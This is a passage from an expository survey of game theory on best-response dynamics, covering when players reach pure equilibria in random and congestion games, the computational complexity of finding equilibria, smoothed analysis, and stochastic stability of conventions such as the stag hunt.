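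$$\eta = e^{2(\eta - 1)}.$$

The smallest solution is $\eta \approx 0.2032$. The equilibrium starts with three lines, and all three trees die out with probability $u = \eta^3 \approx 0.0084$, in which case only a tiny share of profiles lead to the equilibrium. If at least one tree survives, it grows very large, and Johnston and colleagues prove that players can then almost certainly reach the equilibrium from every profile that isn't an equilibrium.

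About one equilibrium in 119 is therefore out of reach from most of the game. Since the total number of equilibria has a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the numbers of reachable and unreachable ones have independent Poisson distributions with means $1-u$ and $u$. A game is connected if it has at least one reachable equilibrium and no unreachable ones, which has probability

$$\left(1 - e^{-(1-u)}\right)e^{-u} = e^{-u} - e^{-1}.$$

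Dividing by $1 - e^{-1}$, the probability that the game has an equilibrium at all, gives the connected share. The shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{e^{-u} - e^{-1}}{1 - e^{-1}} = \frac{1 - e^{-u}}{1 - e^{-1}} \approx \frac{0.00835}{0.632} \approx 0.0132.$$

With $n$ players, each line has $n-1$ offspring on average, and the equilibrium starts with $n$ lines.

| Players | Probability that one tree dies out | Probability that all trees die out | Share of games with an equilibrium that aren't connected |
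|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2032 | 0.0084 | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 0.0595 | 0.000013 | 0.00002 |

Some unconnected games still have an equilibrium that players can reach from everywhere. With three players, the same Poisson counts imply that about 0.8% of games with an equilibrium have both one that players can reach from everywhere and one that they can't. About 0.5% have only equilibria that players can't reach from everywhere.

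A second theorem shows that the connected share tends to 1 as the number of players grows, no matter how many actions each player has.

The proof for games with many actions relies on cycles. When only the first two players move, play often enters a cycle. Johnston and colleagues look for cycles of at least $\sqrt{k}$ profiles that many other profiles lead to, and show that each choice of the other players' actions gives such a cycle with probability at least 1/100. At some profile on the cycle, a third player will want to move, which puts the first two players in a different game with its own cycles. The long cycles are therefore all connected, and play can get from them to almost every equilibrium. This argument doesn't work with two players, because there is no third player to take play out of a cycle.

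### Two players

In the top row of the table, the connected share for two players is zero in the limit. Each line has one offspring on average, and a family tree that averages one child per person is certain to die out. The theorem covers only three or more players, but other results confirm the figure for two.

*When "Better" is better than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) proves that when two players have many actions, best responses almost always trap them in a cycle. After the first move, the players alternate and each action has only one best reply, so play is caught in a cycle as soon as a player returns to an action already used. Repeats come early for the same reason that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. After $t$ moves, each player has used about $t/2$ of their $k$ actions, so the next reply is an old one with probability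 about $t/(2k)$. The probability that no action has come up twice is therefore roughly $e^{-t^2/(4k)}$, and play rarely lasts much longer than $\sqrt{k}$ moves without a repeat.

Each new move reaches an equilibrium with probability $1/k$, because the other player's current action has to be the best of $k$ replies. Adding up these chances over the moves before play repeats gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\int_0^\infty e^{-t^2/4k}\,dt = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{k}},$$

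which is also the limiting formula that Heinrich and colleagues derive from an exact expression. With 1,000 actions each, players reach an equilibrium in only about 6% of games, although 63% of games have one.

Players are much more likely to reach an equilibrium if they choose at random among all their improvements instead of always taking the best one. Amiet and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching one then tends to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. The probability that an equilibrium exists tends to the same limit, so players almost always reach one if it exists.

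In large games, the smallest possible traps are much more common when players use best responses than when they accept any improvement. Two actions for each player give a block of four profiles. A block traps players who use best responses if it contains the best reply to each of its four actions and these replies form a cycle. If each player has $k$ actions, there are about $k^4/4$ blocks, each can cycle in two directions, and four given replies are all best with probability $1/k^4$, so a large game has about 0.5 such traps on average. A block traps players who accept any improvement only if both profiles in each of its rows give the column player a higher payoff than every other profile in that row, and the same holds for the row player in each column. With ten actions each, the average number of these traps is less than 1 in 2,000, and it shrinks rapidly as the number of actions grows.

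Large traps are also unlikely in games with an equilibrium. From any profile in the same row or column as the equilibrium, one player can improve by moving straight to it, so none of these profiles can belong to a trap.

### Counting the cycles

In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) count the cycles in two-player games. They draw an arrow from each action to the other player's best reply. An equilibrium is a cycle of the shortest possible length, with one action for each player, where each action is the best reply to the other.

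A cycle that uses $\ell$ actions of each player needs $2\ell$ particular replies to be best, which has probability $k^{-2\ell}$. If $\ell$ is small compared with $\sqrt{k}$, there are about $k^{2\ell}/\ell$ possible cycles of this length, so the average number that occur is $1/\ell$. That makes one equilibrium, half a cycle with two actions each, a third of a cycle with three, and so on. Cycles much longer than $\sqrt{k}$ are very rare, because the number of possible cycles falls below $k^{2\ell}/\ell$ when each player has to use so many different actions. The total is therefore about

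$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \approx \log\sqrt{k} = \tfrac12 \log k,$$

and the longest cycle has a length of order $\sqrt{k}$. With 10,000 actions each, a game has only about five cycles on average, including one equilibrium.

Heinrich and colleagues show that players are about equally likely to end up in a cycle of any given short length. Cycles with ten actions each are a tenth as common as equilibria, but players end up in them about as often. On average, about ten times as many starting points therefore lead to each such cycle as to each equilibrium. If players were equally likely to end up in each individual cycle instead, they would reach an equilibrium fairly often.

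### Fixed rotation and random order

Players in a connected game reach an equilibrium with probability 1 if they move in random order, as in any weakly acyclic game. But Heinrich and colleagues show that taking turns in a fixed rotation almost never leads to an equilibrium in large games with three or more players.

The reason is similar to that for two players. Under a fixed rotation, a player who faces the same actions by the others as on an earlier turn responds the same way. The next player then also faces the same situation as before, so play repeats forever. With $k$ actions each, there are $q = k^{n-1}$ combinations of the others' actions. By the birthday argument, one of these comes up again after about $\sqrt{q}$ rounds, while each move reaches an equilibrium with probability about $1/q$. The probability of ever reaching one is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{q}$, apart from factors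 that grow much more slowly. For thirty players with two actions each, Heinrich and colleagues prove that this probability is at most about 3.5%.

Under a random order, a player who faces the same situation again also responds the same way, but someone else may move next, which gets players out of nearly every cycle. In simulations with three or more players, random order led to an equilibrium in about 63% of games, which is nearly every game that has one. Heinrich and colleagues conjectured that with three or more players, the exceptions disappear as games grow. The results on connected games confirm this when the number of players grows. But with exactly three players and a growing number of actions, exceptions remain in the 0.5% of games where all equilibria are unreachable from most profiles.

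Heinrich and colleagues also simulated turn orders between these extremes in three-player games. They added randomly chosen turns to the rotation and then repeated the resulting sequence. With longer sequences, players reached an equilibrium more often but took more moves to get there. Fixed rotation was quickest in the games where it led to an equilibrium.

As we saw, with two players the order of turns after the first move doesn't affect where play ends. A random order takes about twice as long as alternating turns, because half of the turns go to the player who has just moved.

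### When payoffs are related

All these results assume that one player's payoffs say nothing about another's. Karelas and colleagues also count cycles in two-player games where the payoffs are related:

| Payoffs | Average number of equilibria | Average number of cycles, including equilibria | Length of the longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | about $\tfrac12\log k$ | of order $\sqrt{k}$ |
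| Pure conflict | tends to 0 | about $\tfrac12\log k$ | of order $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Symmetric | about 2 | about $\tfrac34\log k$ | of order $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Common interest | about $k/2$ | about $k/2$ | no cycles except equilibria |

In the symmetric games, the players have interchangeable roles, so many cycles have a mirror image in which the players swap actions. In games of common interest, the players' shared payoff is a potential, so every path ends at an equilibrium. These games have very many equilibria, because a profile is an equilibrium whenever its payoff is the highest among the $2k-1$ profiles in its row and column.

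In large two-player games, players need very little common interest for best responses to lead to an equilibrium. *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2024) starts with independent payoffs and then, at each profile, gives the second player the same payoff as the first with probability $p$. As the number of actions per player, $k$, grows, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to 1 for any fixed $p$ above zero, but to 0 if $p$ is zero. When $p$ is above zero, the number of equilibria also grows, roughly as $pk/2$.

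The difference comes from the chance that a single move leads to an equilibrium. When a player switches to their best response, their new payoff is the highest of $k$. With probability $p$, the other player gets the same payoff, which then has about an even chance of also being higher than that player's $k-1$ alternatives. So a move leads to an equilibrium with probability about $p/2$, which doesn't shrink as the number of actions grows, whereas with independent payoffs the probability is only $1/k$.

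When $p$ is small, this result is about very large games. If payoffs coincide at 1% of profiles, players need about 200 moves on average to reach an equilibrium. Play can last that long without repeating only if $\sqrt{k}$ is well above 200, so each player needs far more than 40,000 actions. When payoffs always coincide, the average number of moves tends to $e - 1$, or about 1.7.

Mimun and colleagues point out that there is no obviously natural way to draw a game at random. In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) show that the number of equilibria depends on $\alpha$, the probability that two payoffs are equal. In games with $n$ players and two actions each, there is one equilibrium on average if $\alpha$ is zero, but about $(1+\alpha)^n$ if it is positive. For example, if every payoff is equally likely to be 1 or −1,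 then $\alpha = \tfrac12$, and a game with twenty players has about 3,300 equilibria.

If players make only strictly improving moves, they can almost always reach all of these equilibria from a given start when $\alpha$ is below one half, but some are out of reach when $\alpha$ is one half or more. An equilibrium can be out of reach because every player is indifferent there between their two actions, so nobody gains by moving to it from a neighbouring profile. A profile has this property with probability $\alpha^n$, and there are $2^n$ profiles, so a game has $(2\alpha)^n$ such equilibria on average. With twenty players, that is about 0.01 if $\alpha$ is 0.4 and about 38 if $\alpha$ is 0.6.

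## How long can the paths be, and can anyone predict where they lead?

An improving path in a potential game never visits the same profile twice, but this limits its length only weakly, since a game with 164 players and two actions each has about $10^{49}$ profiles. Whether players settle in a reasonable time depends on how the length of paths grows with the size of the game. Growth is *polynomial* if the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size, such as $n^2$ for $n$ players, and *exponential* if it is more like $2^n$. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

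The size of a game here means the length of its description. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, point out that the question is interesting only if the description is short. A full payoff table for $n$ players has at least $2^n$ entries, and a computer that has time to read it also has time to check every profile. Congestion games have short descriptions, which only need to list the players' choices and the delay on each resource for each number of users.

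### Equilibria as the end of a local search

Suppose $n$ players each choose one of two sides of a room. Each pair of players has a weight, positive if they want to be apart and negative if they want to be together. A player's payoff is the sum of their weights with the players on the other side. When a player crosses the room, the total weight of all pairs split between the two sides changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, so this total is an exact potential.

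Finding the division with the largest total is an NP-hard problem called *Max-Cut*. People often tackle it by *local search*, starting with any division and moving one person at a time across the room, as long as each move raises the total. This procedure, called FLIP, follows an improving path of the game. It stops at an equilibrium, which may not have the largest possible total.

The class *PLS* (polynomial local search) contains problems of this kind. A computer must be able to produce a starting solution, calculate the value of a solution, and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none, all in polynomial time. The class puts no limit on how many improvements the search needs.

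A problem in PLS is *PLS-complete* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in PLS. Nobody has found such a method. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) distinguishes PLS-completeness from NP-hardness. A problem in PLS always has a solution that a computer can check quickly, so it can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

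Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is in PLS, with Rosenthal's potential as the value that players lower. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that it is PLS-complete, even when the resources are roads in a network and each driver has their own origin and destination. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, give a simpler proof that starts by turning the Max-Cut game into a congestion game:

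- each link between two people becomes a resource, which costs nothing for one user and costs each of two users the link's weight;
- each person chooses between "in", which uses all their links, and "out", which uses a private resource that costs half the total weight of their links.

A player who is in receives a penalty equal to the total weight of their links to others who are in. They prefer being in to being out exactly when that total is less than half the weight of all their links. This is the same as preferring the side of the room to which their links have less total weight, so the two games have the same equilibria and the same improving moves.

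### A path that triples in length

PLS-completeness concerns every method of finding an equilibrium, including methods that ignore what the players would do. It does not by itself imply that players take long to settle. But many of the proofs, including this one, use *tight* reductions, which carry exponentially long paths over from one problem to another. The Max-Cut game has starting profiles from which every improving path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so the congestion games do too.

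In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Michel and Scott (2023) construct a particularly simple example of a long path. They start with two linked players and add layers of eight. The players in each layer switch sides one after another, but the third, fifth and seventh have to wait for the layer below.

For instance, the third player has equally heavy links to the second and the fourth. Once the second has crossed, these links cancel out, and a link of weight 1 to the last player in the layer below breaks the tie. The third player therefore wants to cross only after that player has crossed. The second, fourth and sixth players each set off the layer below when they cross, so its whole sequence runs three times.

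If $L_n$ is the number of moves with $n$ layers, then $L_0 = 2$ and

$$L_n = 3L_{n-1} + 8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_n = 6 \cdot 3^n - 4.$$

Two more players, who never move, give the first player in the top layer a reason to start. With 20 layers there are 164 players, and they make about 21 billion moves before they reach an equilibrium. At each step exactly one player can gain by moving, so no revision order can shorten the path.

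No player in this example has more than four links. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, summarise the known results for such limits. If nobody has more than three links, every improving path has at most a constant times $n^2$ moves. With up to four links, paths can be exponentially long, but whether finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete is still open. With up to five, it is PLS-complete.

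Long paths also require a wide range of payoffs. If all weights are whole numbers, each move raises the potential by at least 1, so a path can't have more moves than the sum of the weights' absolute values. The example with 164 players uses weights from 1 to $2^{64}$, and its players keep switching actions for gains that are tiny compared with their total payoffs.

### When a computer can find an equilibrium faster than the players

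Heimann and colleagues also construct a problem that is easy for a computer but slow for local search. We can read it as a game among $2n+1$ players on a line. Each player has five actions, and each pair of neighbours shares a payoff that depends on their two actions. The player at one end also gets a payoff that depends only on their own action. From one starting profile, the only improving path has $2^{n+3} - 7$ moves, which is more than eight million with 41 players.

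A computer can find the profile with the highest total payoff, which is an equilibrium, by working along the line of players. For each action of the current player, it records the best total so far and uses these records for the next player. The players can't do this, because they change one action at a time and never accept a loss.

With two actions per player, every improving path on a line has at most a constant times $n^2$ moves. With three or four actions, some improving paths are exponentially long, but it is unknown whether any starting point has only exponentially long improving paths.

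The same gap between computing an equilibrium quickly and reaching one quickly through best responses exists in road networks where all drivers share an origin and a destination. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar find an equilibrium in polynomial time by replacing each road with $n$ parallel lanes that hold one driver each. The first lane has the delay the road would have with one driver, the second has the delay with two drivers, and so on. The routing of $n$ drivers with the lowest total delay in this new network minimises Rosenthal's potential, and standard methods find it quickly. Yet Ackermann and colleagues prove that some of these games have starting profiles from which every best-response path is exponentially long.

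### Predicting where play will go

To find the particular equilibrium that players will reach from a given start, we could simulate their moves. This takes little memory, because we only store the current profile, but it could take exponentially long.

The class *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and a polynomial-time method for any *PSPACE-complete* problem would give one for every problem in the class. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar prove that finding an equilibrium that players can reach from a given profile of a congestion game is PSPACE-complete. Ackermann and colleagues prove the same for deciding whether best responses can lead from one given profile to another. Listing a path's moves may not be a practical way to prove that the path exists, because there can be exponentially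 many of them.

These results are about the worst case within a class of games, and some games are easier. In supermodular games with two actions and unique best responses, for example, running contagion down and then up quickly finds a reachable equilibrium.

In games without a potential, another question is whether play can settle at all. Mirrokni and Skopalik study this for congestion games where some players add more to congestion than others, or where players have different delays on the same resource.

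| Question | Ordinary congestion games | With unequal weights or player-specific delays |
|---|---|---|
| Does an equilibrium exist? | Always | NP-hard |
| Is a given profile in a sink equilibrium? | Only if it is an equilibrium, which is easy to check | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the game weakly acyclic? | Always | PSPACE-complete |

Random play ends up in a sink equilibrium, so it is also hard to estimate, even roughly, the long-run probability that play is at a given profile.

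The two sink problems are also PSPACE-complete in *anonymous games*, where payoffs depend on how many players choose each action but not on who they are. This is true even when the number of actions is fixed, although a computer can find approximate equilibria of such games in polynomial time. Mirrokni and Skopalik credit Fabrikant and Papadimitriou with showing earlier that recognising profiles in sink equilibria is hard in a model of internet routing.

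Milchtaich proved that congestion games with player-specific delays are weakly acyclic when each player uses one resource at a time. These results don't conflict with his proof, because Mirrokni and Skopalik's players use many resources at once.

### Players who simulate a computer

Mirrokni and Skopalik prove these results by building games in which best responses carry out the steps of a *Turing machine*, a simple theoretical model of a computer. The machine has an internal state and a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol. At each step, it reads one cell, and a fixed rule determines the new symbol, the new state and which neighbouring cell to read next.

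One player's action represents the machine's state, another's represents its position, and one player for each cell represents the symbol there. A tape with 100 cells and three possible symbols has $3^{100}$ possible contents, but the game needs only 100 players to represent them. A *transition player* makes these players update their actions correctly. Two kinds of resources connect them:

- Some resources impose a huge cost on the transition player if they choose an action that doesn't match the current state, position and symbol. The transition player therefore has to follow the machine's rule.
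- Other resources impose a small cost on the players who represent the machine. By using the resources for every symbol except the new one, the transition player gives the cell's player a reason to switch to the new symbol. The state and position are updated in the same way.

The payoffs are set so that the transition player gains by first reading the old symbol, then causing the changes, and then checking that everyone has made them. Control players keep these stages in order, and a *clock player* makes the transition player start again. Each round of best responses therefore carries out one step of the machine.

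Mirrokni and Skopalik connect this with sink equilibria by modifying the machine. It now erases its tape and starts again if the answer to the original problem is yes, and halts if the answer is no. Once it halts, the transition player has an action that leads to an equilibrium. The starting profile is therefore in a sink equilibrium exactly when the answer is yes.

The machine also has a counter that restarts it if it runs for too long, so even if the players begin with a meaningless combination of state and symbols, they end up either at an equilibrium or at the starting profile. The game therefore has a sink equilibrium with several profiles exactly when the answer is yes. A fast algorithm for deciding whether such games are weakly acyclic would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

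### When players can swap one resource for another

Some congestion games have no long best-response paths, whatever the delays. In the simplest case, each of $n$ players uses one of $m$ resources. There are then at most $nm$ different delays, one for each resource and number of users. We can list them from lowest to highest and replace each delay with its position in the list. This keeps the delays in the same order, so the improving moves remain the same.

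If each delay is replaced by its position in the sorted list of all possible delays, Rosenthal's potential is a sum of $n$ numbers, none larger than $nm$. Every move lowers the potential by at least 1, so players can make at most $n^2m$ moves. For 100 drivers and 10 roads, the limit is 100,000 moves, even if the original delays differ by factors of billions.

Ackermann and colleagues extend this to *matroid* games. In these games, a player's choices all contain the same number of resources, and for any two choices, the player can swap any resource found only in the first for some resource found only in the second and get another permitted choice. For example, a player might have to connect several towns with as few links as possible. A best response in such a game is equivalent to a series of one-for-one swaps, none of which replaces a resource with one with a longer delay. If each player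 uses at most $k$ resources, the players therefore reach an equilibrium after at most $n^2mk$ best responses. Finding the equilibrium with the lowest total delay can still be NP-hard.

Routes through a road network don't have this property, because a driver may have to replace one road with two. Positions in the list then no longer show whether a switch reduces the driver's delay. If the delays in the game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, replacing a road with delay 8 with two roads with delays 3 and 4 reduces the driver's delay by 1, but the total of the positions rises from 5 to 7.

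Ackermann and colleagues prove that exchanges like this are enough to make long paths possible. Suppose some player's choices don't form a matroid, even after we remove every choice that contains another permitted choice. We can then build a game from players with such choices where some best-response path works like a binary counter. Each group of players represents one digit, and the path counts through all $2^n$ values of $n$ digits. The construction requires freedom to decide how the players share resources, so it doesn't show that every game without the matroid property has such a long path.

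### Ignoring small gains

Players might settle sooner if they moved only for a substantial gain. In an *$\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium* of a congestion game, no player can reduce their cost by more than a share $\varepsilon$. Chien and Sinclair proved that players reach one quickly under conditions that Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues (2011) restate in *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays*. All players must have the same choices, delays must be positive and never fall with use, and one more user must multiply a delay by at most $\alpha$. The players who can save more than a share $\varepsilon$ must also take turns in a set way, with the one who has the largest gain moving at each step.

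The potential $\Phi$ is at most the players' total cost, so some player $i$ has a cost of at least $\Phi/n$. If player $i$ can reduce this cost by a fraction $\varepsilon$, doing so lowers the potential by at least $\varepsilon\Phi/n$. Otherwise, some other player $j$ can reduce their own cost by a fraction $\varepsilon$, and we need to show that this reduction is not too small.

Player $i$ could copy player $j$'s new choice, and would then pay at most $\alpha$ times what player $j$ would pay there. Since this would not save player $i$ a share $\varepsilon$, player $j$'s new cost must be at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\alpha$ times player $i$'s current cost. Player $j$'s old cost was higher still, so player $j$ saves more than

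$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\alpha n}\,\Phi.$$

The potential therefore falls by at least this share at every step. With 100 players, $\alpha = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an initial potential of ten million, players need at most about 36,000 moves.

Without these conditions, approximation may not help. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete even when players ignore savings up to a fixed share of their cost, however large that share is. Ackermann and colleagues' binary counter also still works if players move only when they can at least halve their cost.

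Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar note that a computer can quickly find a profile where no single move lowers the potential by more than a small fraction. Such a profile need not be an approximate equilibrium, because a player whose cost is a tiny part of the potential might still be able to halve that cost.

Magniez and colleagues study games where some delays are negative, for example because an authority pays people to use certain roads. If all delays are negative, players still reach an approximate equilibrium quickly under similar conditions. If some are positive and others negative, finding one becomes PLS-complete, even when all players have the same choices. Positive and negative delays can nearly cancel out, so a player may have a very small total delay while using resources with large individual delays.

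### Random changes to the payoffs

Michel and Scott's 21-billion-move path depends on exact ties between heavy links, which a link of weight 1 then breaks. A small random change to the heavy links' weights would usually remove these ties. *Smoothed analysis* measures the average number of steps a procedure takes after such a change, for the worst choice of the original numbers. The parameter $\phi$ is the highest probability density allowed for any random weight, so a larger $\phi$ allows the noise to be smaller.

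The total weight between the two sides of the room is bounded, so most moves on a very long path can bring only tiny gains. With random weights, any particular move is unlikely to bring a gain that is positive but tiny. The hard part is ruling out such gains for all possible sequences of moves at once. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, do this by showing that the moves in a long block are very unlikely to all bring tiny gains.

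| Network | Number of moves, at most |
|---|---|
| Any | $\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ |
| Everyone linked to everyone | $O(\phi\, n^{7.83})$ |
| Sparse | $\phi$ times a polynomial in $n$ |

The bound for all networks, by Chen and colleagues, grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. No better general bound seems to have appeared since 2019. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) proves the bound for fully linked networks. Schwartzman's *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (2023) proves the bound for sparse networks, which applies when we can divide the links into slightly fewer than $\log n$ sets without loops.

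These bounds help explain why FLIP usually finishes quickly in practice, but they are far above realistic running times. For 100 players, $n^{7.83}$ is more than $10^{15}$.

Noise doesn't always keep paths short if players can move in groups. Michel and Scott study a version of FLIP where up to three players can cross together if this raises the total. Even with random weights and a random start, some paths have at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ moves for some positive $c$. On these paths, three players sometimes cross together when one of them crossing alone would have raised the total more. It is not known whether paths can be this long if the players always make the move that raises the total most.

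For congestion games, *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) introduced a model that adds random noise to each resource's cost at each number of users. In this model, *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) shows that players who ignore small gains reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time on average. The number of moves depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest resource costs, and noise makes extremely low costs unlikely. The games used in Skopalik and Vöcking's hardness result must therefore be sensitive to small changes in costs.

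### Does it help to look for mixed equilibria?

Every pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium in which no player randomises. Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is therefore no harder than finding a pure one, and could be easier.

In general games, finding a mixed equilibrium belongs to the class *PPAD*, which includes many problems for which a fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. In congestion games, it belongs to both PPAD and PLS, and the problems in both make up the class *CLS*, for continuous local search. A typical CLS problem is to find a point where gradient descent stops because no small step in a permitted direction lowers a smooth function at a noticeable rate. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in CLS also have no polynomial-time algorithm.

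Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete, but their proof needs interactions among five players at a time. This left open whether the problem is easier in more structured games. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) show in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that it is still CLS-complete for drivers in a road network, even if the delay on each road is proportional to the number of users, and for players on a network who have two actions each and share a payoff with each neighbour.

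The proof starts with the problem of finding a stopping point of gradient descent for a quadratic function. Such a function can contain squares like $x^2$, but the potential of a game with pairwise payoffs contains only products of different players' probabilities. The proof therefore represents each variable by two players, with probabilities $x$ and $y$, and replaces $x^2$ with $xy$. This works only if both players choose the same probability.

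Additional players control whether the copies agree. If any of these control players randomises in equilibrium, certain pairs of copies must agree, and the copies' probabilities give a solution. If none of them randomises, their pure actions solve a separate local search that encodes the same problem. Every equilibrium of the game therefore gives a solution, so allowing players to randomise does not make equilibria easy to find.

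### Paths to equilibria that survive small mistakes

When hares are worthless in the stag hunt, hare-hare is an equilibrium only because each hunter is certain that the other will hunt hare. If there were any chance of the other hunting stag by mistake, hunting stag would be better. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of games where players must choose every action with at least some small probability, as that probability goes to zero. This rules out hare-hare, so only stag-stag is perfect in this game.

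*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary best responses with those of players who take possible mistakes into account. These players choose what is best if nobody makes a mistake, and break ties by considering what would happen if someone did. In potential games, finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete, just like finding a pure equilibrium, but the paths to the two kinds of equilibrium can differ greatly in length.

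In one class of games, play stops quickly under ordinary best responses but can take a long time to stop under best responses that allow for mistakes. These games replace each player in the Max-Cut game with a team of three, who vote on which side the team takes. All players get the same payoff, which includes a small bonus for each team that votes unanimously. Under ordinary best responses, all teams except perhaps one soon become unanimous. Play then stops because no single member can change a unanimous team's side, even if the team would do better on the other side.

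If a player considers that a teammate might vote the wrong way by mistake, their own vote may be decisive, so they vote for the better side and their teammates follow. The teams now make the same moves as the players in the original Max-Cut game, which can take exponentially long.

In another class of games, play ends sooner when players allow for mistakes. Two extra players each choose between $d$ and $e$. If both choose $e$, everyone gets a large reward and a bonus for each player on the left side of the room. Otherwise, everyone plays the usual Max-Cut game. If both extra players start at $d$, neither gains by switching alone, so the others may have to follow an exponentially long path. But if each allows for the other choosing $e$ by mistake, both switch to $e$. Everyone else then moves to the left, and play soon stops.

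Perfect equilibria are also harder to recognise. To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, a computer only has to compare each player's action with that player's alternatives. But deciding whether a pure profile is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, even with only three players who all have the same payoffs.

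## How can players leave an equilibrium once they are in it?

Players who make only strict improvements never leave an equilibrium, but people do abandon conventions. They may do so by switching between equally good actions, making mistakes, or experimenting. Someone outside the game may also push them to leave, as the next section discusses.

### Switching between equally good actions

In this game both players always get the same payoff:

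| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

At (top, left), the column player would get less by moving, and the row player gets 1 from either action. If the row player switches to bottom, the column player can raise their own payoff to 2 by moving right. No path leads back to (top, left), because (bottom, right) is a strict equilibrium.

Players who break ties at random are certain to leave the equilibrium this way eventually. If a randomly chosen player moves at each step and chooses between two tied best responses with equal probability, the players reach (bottom, right) after eight steps on average, even though the row player may switch back to top before the column player moves.

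In a game with an exact potential, the potential stays the same when a player switches between equally good actions. Players who make only these switches and improving moves can therefore never reach an equilibrium with a lower potential than the one they left.

### Counting mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, let players make mistakes. In the simplest version, a player who revises their action chooses a best response with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another action with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

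Because a series of mistakes can lead from any profile to any other, play now never settles for good, and the long-run share of time it spends at each profile doesn't depend on where it starts. A profile is *stochastically stable* if this share doesn't shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

The *resistance* of a move from one equilibrium to another is the smallest number of mistakes needed to cause it, not counting best responses. A move with resistance $k$ has a probability of order $\varepsilon^k$, so when mistakes are rare, players almost always leave by the route that needs the fewest. If there are only two equilibria and play always settles at one of them between mistakes, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable.

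Suppose 20 hunters each play the stag hunt against the other 19, and at each step a randomly chosen hunter can change their action. Hunting hare always gives a payoff of 3, and hunting stag gives 4 times the share of the others who hunt stag. Stag is therefore better only if at least 15 of the other 19 hunt it.

- *Leaving all-stag takes 5 mistakes.* After four, the 16 remaining stag hunters each see 15 others and stay. After a fifth, the 15 who remain each see only 14 others, so they want to switch. If one of them revises next, hare becomes best for everybody, and play goes to all-hare without further mistakes.
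- *Leaving all-hare takes 15 mistakes.* Nobody wants to switch to stag until 15 others hunt it.

All-hare is therefore the only stochastically stable equilibrium, although everyone earns 3 there instead of 4. Hare is the *risk-dominant* action, meaning the better choice against someone who is equally likely to choose either action.

We can also calculate how much time the hunters spend at each equilibrium. In the long run, the number of stag hunters rises from any level to the next as often as it falls back. Going up from all-hare, each of the first 15 steps is a mistake and its reverse is a best response. For the last five steps, it is the other way round. Multiplying these ratios gives

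$$\frac{\text{time at all-stag}}{\text{time at all-hare}} = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{15-5}.$$

Even if one revision in ten is a mistake, all-hare is about 3.5 billion times as common as all-stag.

### More than two equilibria

With more than two equilibria, we also have to consider indirect routes between them. Suppose we draw an arrow from every equilibrium except one to another equilibrium, so that following the arrows always leads to the one without an arrow. The arrows form a *tree*, and the equilibrium they lead to is its *root*. The cost of the tree is the sum of the costs of its arrows. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if it is the root of a tree with the lowest cost.

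This rule comes from a general formula for random processes, in which the long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at that state. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its arrows. A tree whose arrows require $k$ mistakes in total contributes an amount of order $\varepsilon^k$, so the trees with the fewest mistakes dominate the sum when mistakes are rare.

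Listing the trees soon becomes impractical, as *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) points out. With ten equilibria, each is the root of 100 million trees. Ellison (2000), in a paper on how quickly conventions change, offers a shortcut with two numbers. They refer to an equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, the profiles from which players without mistakes are certain to reach it. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, restates them as follows:

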